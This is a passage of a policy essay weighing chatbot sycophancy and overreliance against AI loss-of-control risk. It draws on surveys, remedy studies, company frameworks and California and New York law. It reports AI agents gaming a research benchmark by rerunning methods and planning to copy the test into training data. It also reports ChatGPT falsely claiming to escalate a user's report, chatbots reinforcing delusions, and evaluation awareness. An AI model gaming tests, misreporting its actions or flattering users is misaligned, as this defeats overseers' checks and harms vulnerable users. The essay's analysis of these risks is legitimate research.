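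Thorstad's criticisms are convincing against the claim that extinction must outweigh everything else. They do not affect the calculation for people alive today, which does not depend on any later century. His models also cover only extinction, so they do not measure how bad it would be if people survived but permanently lost control. He also concludes that if researchers overlooked three large factors, they have probably overlooked others, and this lesson applies to both sides.

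### Losses that nobody can undo

An expected value calculation already includes everything people would lose in an irreversible disaster, so adding extra weight for irreversibility can count the same loss twice. People have an additional reason to avoid irreversible steps when they expect to learn something useful by waiting.

Suppose a government could permanently hand its courts to an AI. The change would be worth 10 points if the AI is trustworthy and −10 if it is not. If both are equally likely, handing them over today has an expected value of 0. If the government first tests the AI for ten years, it can hand over the courts only if the AI passes. If the tests are reliable and the delay subtracts 1 point, waiting has an expected value of half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. Economists call this advantage of waiting "option value".

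Option value, the benefit of being able to change course later, is a reason to favour work that keeps AI systems correctable, because that work remains useful whichever side is right about superintelligence. But this benefit depends on people using the time before they decide well. A society that had stopped checking what AI told it might wait ten years and learn nothing, so protecting people's judgement preserves some of this benefit.

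The argument gives less support for postponing work on chatbots. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but nobody can reverse a suicide, and a child who leaves school unable to reason through a problem may never fully catch up. If the company fixes its product later, that does not undo such harms for the people who suffered them during the delay.

### Do present victims have a stronger claim?

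Many people feel that helping a person in danger now should come before slightly reducing a remote risk. Some philosophers defend this view by arguing that we should compare claims one person at a time instead of adding up benefits across everyone. On their view, a user whom a chatbot is encouraging towards suicide has a stronger claim than any one person protected by the programme to prevent extinction, because the user could lose their life, while the programme lowers each person's chance of death by only one in 100,000 on the hopeful estimate.

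But nobody can know in advance whom the chatbot programme will save either. If it prevents 12,000 harms among 1.2 billion users, each user's chance of serious harm also falls by one in 100,000, and that harm is usually less bad than death. If we judge the programmes by what each person can expect in advance, the extinction programme has the stronger claim on the hopeful estimate and a much weaker one on the cautious estimate. In hindsight, the chatbot programme would almost certainly have helped somebody, while the extinction programme would probably have made no difference. Philosophers disagree about which of these viewpoints matters.

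Responsibility is a better reason to favour present victims, at least for some organisations. A company whose chatbot reinforced someone's delusions owes that person something, and funding research on superintelligence does not make up for the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a strong duty to fix their own chatbots, but an independent foundation that did not cause the harm has much less reason to put that work first.

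### Slightly worse judgement in a billion people

The comparison so far has counted only serious harms, but people who would put everyday reliance first are often more concerned about very many people becoming slightly worse off. Suppose that each year, chatbot use harms a billion people by the equivalent of losing a thousandth of a year of life each, or just under nine hours. The annual total is a million years of life, the same as if 25,000 people died with 40 years left to live. That is about 40 times what the chatbot programme achieved, yet no survey could reliably detect the effect in any one person.

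By the same arithmetic, if chatbots improve a billion people's lives by nine hours a year, the benefit is as large as the harm. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, since a default chatbot can flatter people and still make their choices more accurate on average.

It is also doubtful that nine hours of slightly worse life for a billion people is as bad as 25,000 deaths. Someone who refuses to add up small harms across many people will give those harms very little weight. Yet transport planners routinely add up the minutes that drivers save, and a society that never added up small effects would neglect noise, mild pollution and other things that make many lives a little worse.

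Errors of judgement that all push in the same direction can matter more than a larger number of random ones. If chatbots led one voter in 200 to switch to the same side, they could reverse an election that would have been decided by less than a percentage point. Measuring whether popular chatbots push people toward the same errors would therefore be more useful than another estimate of how much they harm the average user.

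### If ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe

On the accumulative view that Kasirzadeh describes, weakened institutions and poor judgement could themselves help bring about an existential catastrophe. The chatbot programme then gets credit for a second benefit. Here is a simple version, again with invented numbers:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover

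If there is a 20% chance of a shock and a 10% chance that society would fail to recover from it, the overall chance is 2%. The chatbot programme spares one user in 100,000 from serious harm, so suppose it reduces the chance of failing to recover by one part in 100,000. That would save

8,000,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 1,600 expected lives

which is more than the 600 from the harms it prevents directly. A much larger effort that reduced the chance of failure by one part in 1,000 would save 160,000, twice the hopeful figure for the extinction programme.

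On the accumulative view, a common harm can't be neatly separated from a possible catastrophe, but both sides of the comparison then depend on an input that can't be measured. Good schools, honest courts and local newspapers also help a society recover from shocks, perhaps more effectively than better chatbots. The same calculation could therefore favor funding journalism over AI safety, a conclusion the view's supporters may not want.

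### What the public and experts worry about most

Surveys show what people fear, though they can't supply the missing probabilities. In the Quinnipiac University Poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. A flattering chatbot fits neither answer well, because nobody is using it to harm humanity and it is not acting on its own.

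Other polls ask about AI more generally. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew also found that 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expected job losses within a decade. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These answers show broad unease, but a person can want human control without ranking an AI takeover above other dangers.

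A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a similar question before it began, which shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked. AI experts are also not necessarily experts in its dangers, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

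The most direct comparison comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts chose up to three of 24 risks that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". These came top:

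| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Overreliance ranked eighth in this list but only 20th when experts rated how severe each risk was. Part of the gap may come from the severity scale, which covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but had no category for harm to relationships or to the ability to reason. The experts also rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, whereas everyone could choose from the whole list of concerns.

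For misalignment, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they took practical, affordable precautions. But "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including overreliance, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size. Those figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

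The rankings also depend on how the researchers divided up the risks. Deference appears under both "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy", and AI escaping human control falls under misalignment, dangerous capabilities and risks from groups of AI agents. The experts answered before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which might have changed their views on those three risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so a funder applying the formula for an extra dollar would still have to estimate solvability separately.

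## How far sycophancy can be fixed, and by whom

A funder deciding whether to pay for work on sycophancy needs to know what would happen without the money. If companies, courts and regulators will fix the problem anyway, a safety researcher adds little by working on it and might do more good working on loss of control. But if companies profit from sycophancy, it may persist unless outsiders find remedies and press companies to adopt them. The answer depends on how hard the technical problem is and who has a reason to solve it.

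### Changing what training rewards

Since 2023, developers have had one remedy, which is to train models further on artificial examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models would agree with a user's wrong sum even when they could tell it was wrong, and that this training stopped them from doing so. It worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims that the model could not judge for itself, presumably because those examples teach a model little about keeping to its own judgment.

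Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. In the earlier example, a model is equally likely to agree with a false statement or correct it, and agreement scores 0.2 points more. If developers subtract 0.2 from every agreeing answer, the advantage disappears, and the model still agrees half the time however hard the training pushes. Real answers of each kind have a range of scores, so for a single question the penalty becomes

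penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × score) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for corrections)

where β is again the strength of the training. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising. However, it doesn't remove the agreement that was there before training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong, since penalising all agreement would punish the model for siding with users who are right. That makes it better suited to factual questions than to personal advice.

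*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers records a simple feature like agreeableness but not everything a rater values. This is a reasonable warning against relying on more of the same ratings, but developers can add other signals, such as a penalty or an automatic check. Preference data also do not always favour agreement, since truthful answers scored higher on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

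### Asking instead of telling

An easier remedy is to change the model's input rather than the model. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They turned each into ten statements that varied in how certain the speaker sounded and whose opinion they expressed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of those models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

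Replies to questions were hardly sycophantic. Replies to statements scored about a quarter of the scale higher, and "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. The estimates below come from a statistical model and are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy (lower is better) |
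|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Tell the model to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Have a separate model turn the statement into a question first | −0.55 |

Users can rephrase their own statements as questions, asking "Was I unfair to my sister?" instead of saying that they weren't. The UK AI Security Institute, where Dubois works, cautions that the study used single artificial messages, whereas real conversations are longer and sometimes call for emotional support. Another weakness is that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded their own replies along with the others. Rephrasing can also discard information. Someone who writes "I'm convinced my neighbours are poisoning me" has told the chatbot something about their state of mind that "Are my neighbours poisoning me?" leaves out.

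The plain instruction not to flatter, which helped in this study, can backfire. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates. The instruction made Meta's Llama model agree with users more. Two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed with users more than they did without it.

### Fixes found by AI agents

AI agents can now search for better training methods at low cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and shared its score with the others. The agents could not train the model on test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

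The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on, including sycophancy, and the improvements carried over to a test they had never seen and to larger models. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the small model write its own unflattering answers and then learn from them, which builds on the 2023 work with artificial examples. In repeat runs, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect one.

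Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

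In a trial closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten faults together. With about 2,400 examples, the trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

In 39 of 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. One agent planned to imitate the sycophancy test in its training data and defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the monitors might miss more cheating by an agent that tried harder to hide it.

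The agents also had a narrow target, because Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief. The results therefore provide little evidence about flattery in a quarrel. The researchers rejected any method that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but those checks would not detect whether a model had become stubborn.

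### Stubbornness, coldness and unhappy users

Reducing sycophancy commonly makes models stubborn as a side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models. After a model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or supplied a reference note with real evidence. A good model should ignore the pressure and accept the evidence.

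The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1 to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it used evidence to correct its mistakes fell by about 50 points. When it was trained on both skills together, it gave in 26 points less often on those questions than before training, and accepted evidence slightly more often. On a set of mathematics problems, though, the joint training made it give in more often. Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, gave in more often on all four sets of questions after training meant to make it firmer. The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting evidence is therefore common but not inevitable, and a developer who measures only agreement will miss it.

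Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models changed an answer after a user contradicted it with how often they changed it after a source described as trustworthy contradicted it. The contradicting claim was right in half the cases.

| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts the trusted source's claim |
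|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 mostly keeps its own answer whoever disagrees, and gives nearly the same weight to a user's unsupported opinion as to a textbook. It looks far better on a test that measures only sycophancy, but this behavior suits a user whose opinion is wrong better than one who is trying to correct the model.

They argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is partly an excess of a useful ability, revising an answer when new information arrives. When they disabled a tiny set of connections that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. Models also followed a user's false claim about equally often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that such agreement is mainly an attempt to please the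 user. The finding may not hold for personal advice, where the user's feelings matter more than in a multiple-choice quiz.

Making a chatbot less flattering can also make it unpleasant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report released with the model, says that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. In the quiz, though, Sonnet 5 adopted users' claims 78% of the time. Both results can be true, because an improvement on a company's own measures may not extend to every kind of sycophancy.

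Customer preferences are another obstacle to fixing sycophancy. People in several experiments preferred the flattering chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days the company gave paying customers GPT-4o back, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer.

### Are the newest models better?

Newer models do better in some of the most dangerous conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and had newer models write the next reply. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original chatbots had, but all of them still produced some. Among them, the newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often when it saw more of the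 earlier conversation.

The comparison with the original chatbots exaggerates the progress. Most of the conversations came from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen these conversations because they had gone wrong, so a second attempt would probably go better even with the same model.

Companies also differ in how their chatbots respond to delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who showed signs of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. The lead author, Luke Nicholls, told PC Gamer such reinforcement was "a preventable alignment failure". If some companies can largely avoid it with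 much the same technology, the others have little excuse. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported in October 2026, answers that fed delusions fell by 73.8%, which would still leave about a quarter of them.

Progress can also reverse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the hidden instructions in its own app. That fix does not automatically protect people who use the models through another company's product. By July, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's tests of user wellbeing and related matters.

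Outsiders have two reasons to be careful with such results. First, most tests use the interface for software developers, while the public uses an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences, although in the app GPT-5 still reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did. Second, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's own tools linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication whether this made the model look better or worse.

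### Where company rules put each risk

Companies have some commercial reasons to reduce flattery. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after a public outcry, and Google advertised reduced sycophancy when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Businesses that pay for AI to check contracts or code have no use for a model that approves everything. Companies have the least incentive to reduce flattery for people who use a chatbot as a confidant, because those users may leave if it becomes less agreeable.

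How a company classifies a problem affects what it does when a test goes badly. The three leading American developers each have a framework for severe risks that describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards those abilities would require, but these frameworks generally don't cover sycophancy.

- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and lists a model's undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies. The rule against sycophancy is in the Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should behave. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests before a release.
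- **Anthropic.** Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks. The system card for Mythos 5.2, whose contents Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers alignment risk under that policy and puts "safeguards and harmlessness" in a separate chapter. In Anthropic's September card, that was the heading for user wellbeing. Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants the model to have, warns against flattery and against encouraging unhealthy reliance.
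- **Google DeepMind.** The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might resist human control. It also added harmful manipulation, but this means a model powerful enough for someone to misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan would not qualify.

It is reasonable to treat everyday harms separately from catastrophic ones, since a flattering reply is far less dangerous than a bioweapon. But this leaves everyday harms without a published limit that would stop a release. A company could launch a model that encouraged more emotional reliance than the last one without breaking its safety framework, as long as its staff judged the result acceptable.

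The case of Allan Brooks suggests that detecting sycophancy is not always the obstacle to fixing it. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks persuading him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later analysed the transcript and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. This does not establish that anyone at OpenAI received a warning at the time. When Brooks finally tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation on for review.

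### What the law requires

California has a law for each kind of risk, and both took effect in January 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Their operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

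SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. All of them must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

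A chatbot could tell every user that they were right to cut off their family without breaking any specific rule in California's SB 243 or SB 53. SB 243 regulates disclosure, self-harm and the protection of children, and legislators removed an earlier provision against techniques that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Harm spread across thousands of separate conversations does not meet that definition, however large the total.

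Lawsuits can address some of what the statutes don't cover. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

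Even if the states win, companies will probably do more to prevent suicides and psychotic episodes than to prevent slightly worse judgement in a great many users. The threat of damages gives them a strong reason to act where there is a victim and a transcript, but much less reason where no user could prove a loss. Damages are also a poor deterrent against an AI takeover, the worst outcome of loss of control, because nobody could collect them afterwards. The law has to work beforehand, and so far it mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents.

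Some researchers who study delusional spirals want lawmakers to do more about everyday harm. In an article from Stanford (2026), they propose treating alignment as a public health issue, with standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about safety training and clear rules for responding to a crisis. They accept that monitoring conversations raises privacy concerns. To find people who are losing touch with reality, a company has to examine what its users confide.

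### Who should work on what

People who argue over these priorities don't say how many researchers or how much money are devoted to sycophancy and to loss of control. Both would be hard to count, since a study of honesty could count toward either. Academic interest in sycophancy began rising in 2024, before the largest surge of public interest, so the subject is less neglected than it was, though it may still receive too little attention.

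Without those figures, the evidence on remedies is a better guide to where an extra researcher would help. Companies have the models, the data and some incentive to reduce agreement with plain factual mistakes, and AI agents can do much of the search for remedies. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents look for methods that improve the scores, and people refine the results. Under that plan, work on sycophancy mainly needs people to build better tests of personal advice, of long conversations, and of whether a model that agrees less readily will still accept a good correction. Outsiders are well placed to build these tests because a company has little reason to publicise one that its most popular product fails.

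The same reasoning leads other researchers to focus on loss of control. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that existing tests can measure, and they cite work warning that automated research is more dangerous where people cannot reliably judge the results. Detecting a model that hides its aims is one such case, so it is a poor task to delegate to AI agents, at least until people can dependably check the agents' work.

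Neither arrangement works well for overreliance, because none of these remedies is designed to make people check what they read. A company that profits from frequent use has little incentive to encourage people to manage without its chatbot, and a user who has gradually lost a skill has nothing obvious to sue over. Protecting skills therefore falls mainly to schools, employers and professional bodies. Safety researchers could help them by running the long-term studies that nobody has done yet.
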